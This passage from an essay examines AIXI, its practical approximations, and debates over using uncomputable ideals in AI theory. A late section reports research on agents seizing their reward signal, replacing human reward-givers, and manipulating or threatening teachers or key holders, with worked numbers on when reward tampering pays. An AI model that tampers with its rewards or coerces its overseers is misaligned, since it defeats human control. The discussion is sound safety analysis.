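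The class leaves out some very simple environments. A short program can print a 1 in prime-numbered cycles and a 0 in the others, but no suffix tree predicts this sequence perfectly, since primes don't follow a repeating pattern. Another short program prints a 1 whenever the last bit differs from the one 40 places back. A suffix tree could represent this rule, but it would need a leaf for each of the roughly 10^12 possible blocks of 40 bits and would have to learn each one separately. Solving the linear equations described in the previous section would reveal the rule after about 80 bits. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

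### Fewer futures

A fast predictor still leaves the factor (A·E)^h. In 1999 Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng showed that a planner can remove E from this factor by sparse sampling. For each action, the planner draws C random percepts from the model instead of examining all E, so the tree has (A·C)^h leaves. With 1,000 samples, the average of rewards between 0 and 1 is within 0.05 of the true value at least 98% of the time, whether there are three possible percepts or 2^400. The agent with two actions and 400-pixel images, which could not look even one cycle ahead by brute force, can do so with only 2,000 samples.

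The amount of computation still grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and 1,000 samples for each, 10^120 operations are enough to plan 36 cycles ahead, and the proof requires more samples at longer horizons to keep the errors from adding up. Kearns, Mansour and Ng also proved that a planner that can only sample its model cannot avoid exponential growth in general. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons in each of h cycles and receives a reward only for one particular sequence. Each simulated future tests only one of the 2^h possible sequences.

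MC-AIXI-CTW uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its samples on actions that look promising. Each simulation starts at the present and moves down the tree built so far. At every node it takes the action with the highest score,

```
average reward so far + C × √(log T / T_a)
```

where T is the number of visits to the node, T_a is the number of times the search has tried action a there, and C is now a constant that sets how much to explore. (The averages are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.) Suppose one action has averaged 0.6 over 90 visits and another 0.4 over 10. With C = 1, their scores are 0.83 and 1.08, so the search tries the second one again. When a simulation leaves the tree, it adds one node and takes random actions up to the horizon. The total reward then updates the averages along the path.

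Running simulations can take far less computation than searching the full tree. In noughts and crosses, the agent has 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations, so a full tree over nine cycles has about 10^47 leaves, but the agent played almost perfectly with 2,500 simulations per move.

However, the guarantee is weaker than sparse sampling's. The estimates converge to the values of a full search as the number of simulations grows without limit, but the theorem gives no bound on how many simulations are enough. In 2007 Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos found trees on which this kind of search does far worse than brute force. Suppose the agent can stop after one step for a reward of 0.9, after two for 0.8, and so on down to 0 after ten, but gets 1 if it never stops. Brute force would compare the eleven possible endings and pick the best. In the simulation-based search, continuing looks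 worse than stopping at once until a simulation reaches the end. In T simulations the search continues past the first step only about log T times, and past the second only about the logarithm of that. The number of simulations needed to reach the end is therefore a tower of exponentials, which grows like 3, 15, 3.8 million, and then a number with 1.7 million digits.

### What MC-AIXI-CTW could do

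Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small games and mazes without telling it the rules. They also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that tries each action, continues at random and averages the results. The table lists the resources needed for near-optimal play in six of the tasks and the average reward per cycle with each planner.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Reward, tree search | Reward, simpler planner |
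|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the tiger problem, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. The agent can listen for the tiger, which lowers its reward by 1 and gives the correct position 85% of the time. In the extended version, it can hear the tiger only while sitting but must stand up to open a door, so it has to plan several actions in the right order. This is the only task in which tree search made a large difference. Most of the others tested learning much more than planning, as Veness and colleagues also suspect. That learning can take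 a lot of experience. In poker, the agent needed five million cycles for a game with three cards.

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 states, in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. With a horizon of four cycles, the agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts when a power pill had made them vulnerable.

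The agent also lost AIXI's way of exploring, because few experiments lead to more reward within so short a horizon. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent take random actions while it learned. In Pac-Man, almost all of its actions were random at first, and more than a third still were after 100,000 cycles. They argue that the agent's average reward approaches the optimum over a long enough life, though they admit that the argument is not completely rigorous. It also covers only environments in which every mistake can be undone.

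### Predicting rewards instead of planning

A planning tree grows exponentially because the agent has to find the best action in every situation it might reach. If the agent already knew how it would act in those situations, it could instead simulate 1,000 futures for each first action and average their total rewards. With two actions and a horizon of 50, that takes 100,000 simulated cycles, compared with 10^30 leaves for the smallest tree considered earlier.

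In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which works on this principle. It predicts its own future actions with a mixture over policies and maximises only over the action it is about to take. The values it calculates are right only if it predicts that it will act sensibly later. In the earlier problem with two levers and two pulls, R was the better first choice, with a value of 1.21 against 1.20 for L. An agent that expects to make its second pull at random calculates 1.05 for R and 1.15 for L, so it chooses L. Self-AIXI is supposed to improve with experience, because when it picks better actions than it predicted, its predictions of itself improve, and so do the values it calculates from them.

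*A Model-Free Universal AI* describes an agent called AIQI that has no model of its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but a small fraction of the time it acts at random. Rewards count for less the later they come, so AIQI can ignore those beyond a fixed number of cycles.

AIQI learns from a record of its past actions and the totals that followed them, but the latest totals are not yet complete. If a total covers 10 cycles, the last complete one at cycle 100 began at cycle 90. AIQI therefore inserts totals into the record only at cycles 90, 80, 70 and so on. At cycle 101 it uses a second predictor with totals at cycles 91, 81, 71 and so on, and it needs ten such predictors altogether. It also rounds each total to one of M levels. A × M then replaces the factor (A·E)^h, so with two actions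 and M = 100, AIQI calculates 200 probabilities per decision.

AIQI is still uncomputable, because each of its predictors is a universal mixture. The theorem also requires the mixture to contain the true distribution of AIQI's own future rewards. That distribution depends on how AIQI acts, which depends on the mixture. *A Model-Free Universal AI* avoids this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult it. The oracle answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. No program can compute such an oracle, although some such oracles are limit computable.

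Given the oracle, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen ε of the best value still achievable, with probability 1, in every environment of the class. No deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can do this for every ε below 1/4. The same techniques show, without the strong assumptions that Catt and colleagues needed, that Self-AIXI behaves near-optimally. The guarantee for AIQI concerns only the value still achievable. In the heaven-and-hell example, an agent that has chosen hell can never earn reward again, so anything it does afterwards counts as optimal. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the agent may take to learn.

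### Training a network on random programs

The Solomonoff prior of given data is hard to compute, but it is easy to draw random data from the prior by feeding coin tosses to a universal machine and recording what it prints. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) used this method to train neural networks. A network that minimises its average logarithmic loss on such data gives each next symbol the same probability as the mixture. With limits on program length, running time and output, a large enough network would learn the time-bounded mixture if training found the best solution. The programs are run during training, and the trained network then makes each prediction in a fixed number of steps.

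The programs used a language with seven instructions, ran for up to 1,000 steps, and printed at most 256 symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared five network designs in three sizes. They also trained networks on data from random suffix trees, where context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched context tree weighting. The largest LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, came close.

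The networks' predictions of the output of random programs cannot be compared with an exact standard, because nobody can compute one. Every network had a lower loss than a bound calculated from shortened versions of the programs that produced the data, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call this bound rather loose. Larger networks did better. The Transformers were also slightly more accurate than guessing on 15 tasks they had not been trained for, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But they failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. Solomonoff's predictor has no such limit, so the networks had learned something less general. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the networks share its universality.

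Training covered 64 million sequences, about 2^26. If coin tosses determine each program's bits, a particular 26-bit program appears about once per training run, and a particular 40-bit program about once in 17,000 runs. For programs too long to be likely to appear in training, a network has to rely on patterns learned from shorter ones. It may often succeed, because programs share many patterns, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

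In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculate how much error a network adds when it only approximates the ideal mixture. If its average loss is η bits higher than the mixture's, its total squared error, averaged over all environments according to their weights, rises by at most 0.69 η. But in a single environment with a K-bit program, the increase can be as large as about η × 2^K.

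The proof uses beginnings that rarely occur. Suppose the ideal mixture gives a certain beginning a probability of 2^-20, and the network then gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the next 10,000 bits. This raises the network's average loss by at most 10,000 × 2^-20, or about 0.01 bits, which would hardly be noticeable in training. Yet in an environment that always begins this way, the network makes 10,000 useless predictions in a row. Solomonoff's predictor would make only a few errors there if the environment's program is short.

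Choosing the training data can fix this for environments people care about. If a family of environments makes up a share λ of the training data, its penalty is on the order of η/λ, plus a term that grows with log(1/λ). At a share of 1%, the first term is 100η, no matter how rare the family was under the original prior.

### Language models as universal compressors

Language models train on human text instead of the output of random programs. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, argue that predicting the next piece of text in a large and varied collection is still an approximate form of universal compression. A symbol predicted with probability p can be stored in −log₂ p bits, so a symbol with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Training a model to predict well therefore also trains it to compress. If the text comes from many sources,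 the best predictor is a mixture over them that infers from the context which source produced the text.

Strictly, the argument applies only if the network can represent the ideal predictor and training finds it. Li and Teng report that Genewein and colleagues regard the extension to imperfect networks as an open problem. Human text also gives each source a weight different from 2^-l. These weights are useful for human tasks, but they mean that even perfect training would not produce Solomonoff's predictor.

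*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reports that large models compress data very well but do worse than standard compression software once the size of their parameters is included. That size matters here because Solomonoff's weights depend on the length of the explanation, and a model with a billion 16-bit parameters is 16 billion bits long. Small Transformers trained on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound can be competitive even when their parameters are counted, but in the paper's experiments they usually transferred poorly to kinds of data they had not seen.

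Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the comparison between language models and Solomonoff induction. They argue that training a model to predict text makes it imitate the probabilities in the text, and that this objective does not weight explanations by program length. They tested 26 versions of language models, with up to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits, and compared them with a simple counting rule of the kind used in context tree weighting. A mixture that gives such a rule a weight of 0.10 can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median was 36.5. Over 256 digits, the three best settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind.

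The choice of 0.10 matters a great deal. Solomonoff's predictor gives the rule a weight of 2^-K, so if the rule takes 40 bits to program, even the ideal predictor may fall 40 bits behind. The stronger evidence is that some models were still losing ground after 256 digits, because a mixture that gives the rule any nonzero weight must eventually stop losing ground. The three best models behaved like such a mixture. The study also leaves open how the strongest current systems would do. Zenil and colleagues consider Fable and Astra better candidates because they believe these systems also build and test explicit programs.

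### Learning as a way to save time

A trained system can also use what it has learned to shorten a search. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, start from Levin's search, which finds a solution within 2^l times the running time of the best l-bit solver. They consider tasks in which the agent can check every answer, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. An agent could eventually solve such tasks without learning by trying every possible answer, so learning helps only by saving time.

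Each bit of algorithmic information that the training data share with the solution can halve the search, and this is provably the greatest possible speed-up. If a solution is 400 bits long and previous experience supplies 360 of them, the search has to cover 2^40 candidates instead of 2^400. At a trillion candidates per second, searching 2^40 takes about a second, while searching 2^400 would take more operations than the visible universe could have performed.

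If a K-bit program produced the training data, the speed-up cannot exceed 2^K. Data from a simple source therefore helps little, however much of it there is. In particular, data drawn from the Solomonoff prior cannot speed up a solver that already searches all programs in order of length. A network can learn to imitate such a solver from random programs, but it can learn which programs to try first only from real-world data. Human text may be a very rich source of such information. Achille and Soatto assume that the information shared between two samples of human text keeps growing with their size, and derive from this that more training data keeps shortening the reasoning needed for new tasks.

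They also warn that a system with unlimited computing power has no reason to learn any of this. It can score perfectly on every task by brute force, without insight, like what they call a savant. They therefore propose measuring intelligence by success per unit of time. The theory doesn't cover an agent that has to discover from experience what earns a reward, which is the situation AIXI was designed for.

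### In what sense these systems approximate AIXI

The time-bounded mixture approaches Solomonoff's as l and t grow, but MC-AIXI-CTW does not approach AIXI with more computation. With unlimited simulations it would plan perfectly, but only over suffix trees, and its class would exclude the prime numbers even without a limit on D. Like AIXI, it plans with a mixture that favours simple models, but so does any Bayesian agent with a suitable prior. Veness and colleagues present AIXI as a principle for designing such agents, not as an algorithm.

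Mixtures of environment models can be combined. An agent could give half the weight to suffix trees and half to all programs of up to 20 bits, which would let it learn the prime numbers if a program that short generates them. The combined mixture's loss would exceed that of the better component by at most one bit, and its running time would be the sum of theirs. A designer can therefore widen the class of environments step by step, but covering every program of up to l bits this way brings back the factor of 2^l in running time.

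AIQI approaches the best possible behaviour, which AIXI itself may never reach, so it shares AIXI's goal but may act differently. For trained networks, η measures the distance from the ideal predictor only over a limited number of cycles. Every computable predictor is wrong at every step on some computable sequence, so its total error on that sequence grows without limit. Li and Teng's theorem would keep that total finite if η were finite, so η must be infinite over an unlimited run for every computable predictor.

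Even over a limited run, a small η is weaker evidence that an agent will act well than that it will predict well. A particular sequence of 20 button presses has a probability of only 2^-20 if the presses are random, so a network trained on random behaviour could predict badly after that sequence with hardly any effect on its average loss. One of those bad predictions may be of a large reward that doesn't exist, and an agent that plans with this network would then press exactly those buttons.

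## Whether an agent that cannot be run can serve as an ideal

The results so far suggest a short argument for ignoring AIXI:

1. Nobody can run AIXI, and brute-force versions with useful limits need more operations than physics allows.
2. A model of AI must describe something that people can build or at least approach.
3. AIXI therefore tells us nothing about real AI.

Step 2 treats all uses of an ideal alike, but an ideal can define what counts as a correct answer, set a limit that no system can exceed, or help people work out what a certain kind of agent would try to do. The word "approach" is also ambiguous. A program can approach AIXI in the mathematical sense, getting as close as one likes if it runs long enough, and still get no noticeably closer on any computer that could exist.

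### What counts as approaching an ideal

Leike and Hutter use the mathematical sense. They posit that an ideal for a perfect agent must be limit computable, because one that isn't would be "useless to guide practical research". AIXI with an infinite horizon, as Hutter first defined it, is not limit computable, but their ε-optimal version is, so they consider their search for a perfect agent successful.

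The test is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. An agent can fail it merely because it has to detect exact ties, as in the two-button example, and a designer loses nothing by ignoring such a failure. Yet an agent whose first useful answer came after 10^300 years would pass. Limit computability guarantees that more computation helps eventually, but not that a thousand times more than we have now would help at all.

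A guarantee about the limit can even allow bad behaviour at every feasible amount of computation. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) answers criticism of papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI. One paper described a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that eventually respects the logical relations between them. A reviewer pointed out that such a system could still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computation would correct the mistake. The reviewer preferred research on whether "a fixed system is behaving reasonably", such as the discovery that a popular learning algorithm systematically overestimates future rewards. Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but expected other researchers to do it anyway. He wrote that MIRI started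 with uncomputable ideals like Solomonoff induction and worked towards practical methods, so even a doubly exponential running time was progress, because it showed that the method was computable.

In 2012, Hutter answered the objection that AIXI is incomputable mainly by pointing to working systems. AIXItl was computable but still intractable. A brute-force approximation of AIXI was feasible in very small games, such as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and experiments agreed with the theory as far as such limited tests could show. He credited MC-AIXI-CTW with finally silencing the criticism that universal AI was only a theory. But MC-AIXI-CTW does not approach AIXI as computation increases, so it doesn't meet the requirement in step 2.

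Hutter also defended AIXI without relying on approximations, calling it a definition rather than an algorithm, and a "gold standard" at which practical programs should aim. Whether aiming at it helps is an empirical question, and a prediction in his article bears on it. He wrote that it would be sensational if a single algorithm learned hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and he thought a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW could do it. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind reported a single method that learned 49 such games from the screen and the score. Three of them, Joel Veness, David Silver and Shane Legg, had previously worked on AIXI or its approximations. But their method trained a neural network to estimate future rewards, and used neither a mixture of environments nor a search through possible futures. Genewein and colleagues concede that universal AI theory has arguably not been the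 main force behind modern AI.

### Stating the problem before solving it

Unbounded analysis is the study of programs that would need a physically impossible amount of computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defends it in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021) with an episode from the history of chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, had a person inside it. Part of his argument was an attempted proof that no machine could play chess. Poe argued that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before. But no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and even if the machine's own move did, the opponent's reply would not, so he inferred that only a mind could play.

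He had noticed that possible moves branch, which makes chess hard for computers, but he did not realise that a machine could examine the branches one after another. Shannon described this search in 1950. The complete tree is finite, because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, and faster hardware alone would not have been enough. Programmers also needed better ways to evaluate positions and alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already examined.

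Yudkowsky argues that Poe was confused about the task itself, whereas Shannon only lacked an efficient way to do it. His essay *unbounded analysis* illustrates the confusion with a programmer who bases a chess program on the "ideal goodness" of each move. The programmer writes the code that displays the board, uses random numbers for goodness in the meantime, and finds at the end that nobody specified how to calculate it. Asking for a program that would work on an unlimited computer reveals the missing specification much sooner. Before AIXI, "acting intelligently in an unknown environment" was unspecified in the same way.

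A definition also helps to justify shortcuts. Counting a queen as 9 points makes sense as an estimate of how the game would end if both sides played perfectly. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic without first understanding the game tree. They admit that applications have often come before theory, but argue that some of the theory has to come first when mistakes can kill people.

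Yudkowsky's essay also lists ways unbounded analysis can go wrong. Nobody can run the program, so errors that a test would reveal may survive. A theorist may also simplify away the confusing part of the problem. For example, to explain how an agent could trust a successor it designs, one could assume that the agent simulates the successor exactly. But the agent must then be the larger of the two, which rules out the interesting case of a more capable successor. Another mistake is to put the difficulty into an undefined term. AIXI's equation does not cover an agent that can drop an anvil on its own head. Adding a term for "the expected value of all effects on the agent's own hardware" would only name the problem unless there were a way to calculate that value. Yudkowsky considers an easily written paper a warning sign of these last two mistakes.

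Every term in AIXI's equation is defined, and the equation gives a definite answer to what an agent should conclude from its evidence. But it explains almost nothing about how a brain or a computer manages to act sensibly within a second, because it assumes unlimited computation. Whether AIXI simplifies away the confusing part of intelligence therefore depends on what one finds confusing about it.

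### The chess player that Shannon could have built

In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, a reader called gjm objected that Shannon had done much more than Solomonoff. Besides the complete search, Shannon described a chess machine that looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions. People could have built a simple version in 1950, or even out of gears like Babbage's, and it would have beaten some beginners. This refutes Poe without appealing to unlimited computers. But someone who doubts that a machine can learn about the world from evidence can dismiss Solomonoff induction by saying that no possible technology could run it. Limiting program length does not help, gjm argues, because any limit high enough to make the predictor useful would require more computation than the observable universe could have performed.

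The reader then divides progress on a problem into stages. At first, nobody knows how to solve it. Next comes a method that needs infinite computation, then one that needs a superexponential amount, then one that needs a computer the size of the universe, then one that needs several orders of magnitude more computing power than we have, and finally one that we can run. Each stage may require as much insight as the one before. Solomonoff's theory only gets from the first stage to the second, whereas Shannon's article went from a complete search to a player that people could build.

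Another reader, NunoSempere, denied that a limited version must be useless, citing the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Users enter the first few terms of a sequence and get back known sequences that contain them, often with a rule. This is useful and works somewhat like a Solomonoff predictor with a short list of programs. But mathematicians found those rules first, so the encyclopedia does not show that a search through programs could have found them.

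A stronger reply is that MC-AIXI-CTW, which simplifies both the prediction and the planning, is to AIXI roughly what Shannon's second player is to his first. It can be run, although it came nine years after AIXI instead of in the same article. This reply only partly succeeds, because the two main components were developed without AIXI. As Hutter notes, the predictor came from data compression and the search method from computer Go. AIXI's equation gave Veness and colleagues a reason to combine them.

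Chess may not be a typical case. Practical chess programs still search a tree, but the reader John Maxwell points out that an unbounded solution can look nothing like the practical one. With unlimited computing power, one could sort a list by trying every possible order until the items were in sequence. Trying all 2.4 × 10^18 orders of 20 items would take 28 days at a trillion per second, while an ordinary sorting algorithm needs fewer than 100 comparisons. Someone who studied only the first method would learn little about the second. Another reader replies that knowing even the wasteful method is a large step beyond not understanding what sorting is.

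AIXI is a good statement of the problem but a poor test of proposed solutions, because nobody can check in general whether an agent has chosen the action that AIXI would choose. A definition of sorting, by contrast, is useful largely because anyone can quickly check whether a list is in order, which lets a programmer reject bad algorithms. Comparisons with AIXI are possible only in special cases, such as Hutter's very small games, or when a narrower class of environments makes the ideal computable. Grau-Moya and colleagues used such a narrower class when they measured neural networks against context tree weighting.

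### AIXI as an upper limit

Genewein and colleagues, among them Hutter and Legg, use AIXI to study artificial superintelligence. By this they mean a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. One can reason about such systems from below, by extrapolating from present ones, but they may turn out to be very different. AIXI provides a limit from above. It is by definition the agent with the highest score on a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007:

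```
score of agent π  =  Σ_μ 2^-K(μ) × V(π, μ)
```

Here μ ranges over all computable environments, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The sum is the agent's average performance, weighted toward simple environments.

Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is also not a direct guide to building a modern engine. The comparison is helpful, but AIXI lacks the kind of calculable limit that thermodynamics provides. In 1824 Sadi Carnot found that an engine working between two temperatures can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work. For a coal-fired power station at West Thurrock in England, which worked between 838 and 298 kelvin, the limit was 64%, and the station achieved about 36%. Engineers could therefore calculate that no improvement at those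 temperatures would multiply its output by more than 1.8.

AIXI's score on the measure is uncomputable, and so is the score of an actual system. Programs can approximate AIXI's score from below, but any finite amount of computation establishes only a lower bound, which may still rise and so cannot serve as a ceiling. The measure does have a trivial ceiling of 1, but that applies without any theory.

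The score would be hard to interpret even if someone could compute it. If the shortest program for a chess opponent has 5,376 bits, that environment has a weight of less than 10^-1,618, so it would add less than that amount to the difference in score between a world champion and an agent that loses every game. The weights also depend on the universal machine. Leike and Hutter show that when the score uses a different universal prior from AIXI's own, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI is therefore an upper limit only when the score is defined with the same universal machine as AIXI.

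Genewein and colleagues address part of this problem. They point out that a specialised system, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on some sets of benchmarks, and that AIXI is guaranteed to win only when the set is broad enough. AIXI also starts with no knowledge, so a fair comparison with a trained system requires giving AIXI the same training data. Given a library of chess games, AIXI would assign chess far more weight than 10^-1,618. One could also restrict the measure to tasks that interest people, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees.

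Even with the right environments, the limit can be far above anything feasible. In the environment that prints pseudorandom bits, if the generator is secure, every fast agent earns only about half of what AIXI earns. The gap between AIXI and the best existing agent therefore does not show how much improvement is possible, because it could consist entirely of reward that no physical system can earn. The limit also does not show how fast anyone could move towards it. Genewein and colleagues concede that brute force would need very rapidly growing computation for linear gains. They attribute actual breakthroughs to more efficient search, which the definition of AIXI does not describe.

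AIXI is more informative where it does badly, because a lack of computation cannot explain the failure. Suppose an environment generates 400 random bits and reveals them one at a time. No agent can correctly predict more than half of them on average. In the heaven-and-hell example, every agent does equally well on average over the two environments. Such limits apply even to superintelligent systems, and establishing them requires no estimate of future computing power.

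Genewein and colleagues list ignorance among the basic limits of superintelligence, along with physics, the time experiments take, and the difficulty of some computations. They admit that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. Answering such questions requires knowing what information is available and how much computation the task needs, and AIXI helps only with the question of information.

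### Exploratory engineering

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the laws of physics would allow people to write the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. Nobody could do it then, but in 2007 Israeli scientists fitted the Hebrew Bible into an even smaller area. Eric Drexler called this kind of research exploratory engineering, the study of what physical law allows before anyone has the tools to build it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) propose in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* to study future AI the same way, by deriving the behaviour of whole classes of agents from their mathematical structure.

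Muehlhauser and Hibbard exclude the original AIXI because it is uncomputable, and use variants that assume the environment contains a finite amount of information. They state that the results they describe do not depend on infinite computation. But a finite computation can still be physically impossible, as it is for Hibbard's own finite agent. Exploratory engineering in Drexler's sense covers designs that physical law allows, such as a very small encyclopaedia, so this agent does not qualify. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that they are stretching Drexler's definition somewhat.

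Their main example is reward-seeking. They report that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that several kinds of advanced agent would take direct control of their own inputs to maximise reward. They summarise another 2011 paper, by Daniel Dewey, as saying that an agent that depends on people for its rewards would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. Yudkowsky's *unbounded analysis* calls AIXI a watershed in the theory of AI safety, partly because the equation specifies the agent completely, so its defenders could not respond to such problems by saying they had meant something else.

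Although AIXI is completely defined, researchers have disagreed about what it would do. In 2012 Hutter thought that AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because its long-term reward would be small if doing so killed it, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. He did expect it to manipulate or threaten its teacher for more reward. AIXI's behavior also depends on the choice of universal machine, since the contrived priors that Leike and Hutter describe could keep it on an honest policy.

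### What remains without unlimited computation

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.8 per cycle by doing its job. It could instead spend 20 cycles without reward taking control of the reward signal, and then receive 1 in every remaining cycle. Over a horizon of h cycles, doing the job yields 0.8h in total and taking control yields h − 20, so taking control is better if h is greater than 100. If the attempt might fail and leave the agent with nothing, then with a horizon of 1,000 cycles it is better than doing the job only if the probability of success is above 800/980, or about 82%.

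This comparison does not depend on computing power, so this part of the argument still holds. If an agent maximises the reward signal, and taking control of the signal yields more reward, then taking control is the better plan by the agent's own standard, even if the agent cannot calculate that. Computing power affects whether the agent discovers the plan and estimates its value correctly. In Pac-Man, MC-AIXI-CTW planned only four cycles ahead, so it would have kept doing its job in this example. An agent with 10 actions and 256 percepts that searched every future would also keep doing its job, because it could plan at most 35 cycles ahead even with all the operations in the visible universe.

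But the physical limit on brute force is not a reliable protection. An agent that has learned to estimate long-term rewards does not need to search 100 cycles, and an agent that plans in larger steps might treat "take control of the signal" as a single action. Animals with small brains can also end up in this situation. Muehlhauser and Hibbard mention experiments from the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains instead of eating. The rats did not need a plan, because the experimenters had provided the lever. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein cite, an evolutionary search program was supposed to produce a circuit that oscillates. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The program had no model of the world, but it still met the stated criterion in a way its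 designers had not intended.

Applying the argument to a real system also requires evidence that the system maximises its reward signal. AIXI does so by definition, but a network trained with rewards may have learned to do something that was only correlated with reward during training. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question to what degree language models trained by reinforcement learning have implicitly learned to make decisions in AIXI's sense. More computing power would not settle this, because the answer depends on what training produces.

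Some proposed remedies likewise do not depend on unlimited computation. Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe a solution that Hibbard published in 2012, in which the agent has some prior knowledge of its environment and maximises a function of its internal model instead of a reward signal. If its goal is to have many diamonds in a box, it has no reason to hold a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, because that would change what it sees but not the number of diamonds in its model. A limited agent could still form a wrong model, and it would then pursue its goal as if that model were correct.

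Conclusions about what an agent can do are much less likely to carry over from AIXI to physical agents. Suppose the reward channel accepts only messages with a valid digital signature, and anyone with unlimited computing power could derive the secret key from public information. The signature would not stop AIXI, which needs no time to calculate, but it could stop every physical agent from forging messages if deriving the key takes more operations than the visible universe allows. A safety argument based on AIXI would then wrongly dismiss a protection that works against forgery. It would still be right that the agent has a motive to get around the signature, and manipulating or threatening the key holder may take very little computation.

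## Ideals that count the cost of computing

A physical agent constantly has to choose which calculations to do first and when to stop, but AIXI gains nothing from such choices because it finishes every relevant calculation before it acts. Some researchers conclude that AIXI leaves out a defining part of intelligence, and that researchers who try to approximate it more closely may be working toward the wrong goal. Defenders of unbounded analysis argue that people should state a problem before looking for an efficient solution. This does not address the objection, because the critics think AIXI is a formulation of a different problem.

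### Intelligence as a response to scarcity

This view is older than AIXI. Economists of the 1950s often assumed that people know their options and can calculate which is best. Simon (1953), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, instead proposed a model for organisms with limited computational ability, an approach that became known as bounded rationality. In the version published in 1955, Simon counts the limits of an agent's mind among the constraints of its problem, like an animal's top running speed.

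Simon's main simplification is to divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and look for an option that guarantees a satisfactory outcome. A house seller who receives offers one at a time might accept the first offer of at least $15,000. In chess, a satisfactory outcome might be a position that is clearly won. Eight moves by each side allow about 10^24 continuations, but when Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100. Two positions are not much evidence, and he admits that the reduction depends on how many winning positions a player can recognise.

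In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system must be finite, cope with tasks that arrive at any moment and lose value with delay, and accept tasks for which it has no method. Having insufficient resources is a stricter condition than having limited ones, since a pocket calculator has limited memory but enough for every sum it accepts. By Wang's criterion, neither the calculator nor AIXI is intelligent, because neither ever faces a task that exceeds its resources.

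According to Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter took the opposite view in 2007 and called resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

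Wang does not propose dividing ability by brain size, so the rat, though a good objection to that measure, does not count against his definition. The powerful computer is a problem for him, but he accepts that a machine with enough resources for all its tasks would be computing, not showing intelligence. This part of the dispute is largely about words, and Wang says he does not consider Legg and Hutter's definition wrong. He also counts an attempt to adapt as intelligent even if it fails. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to his article, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role.

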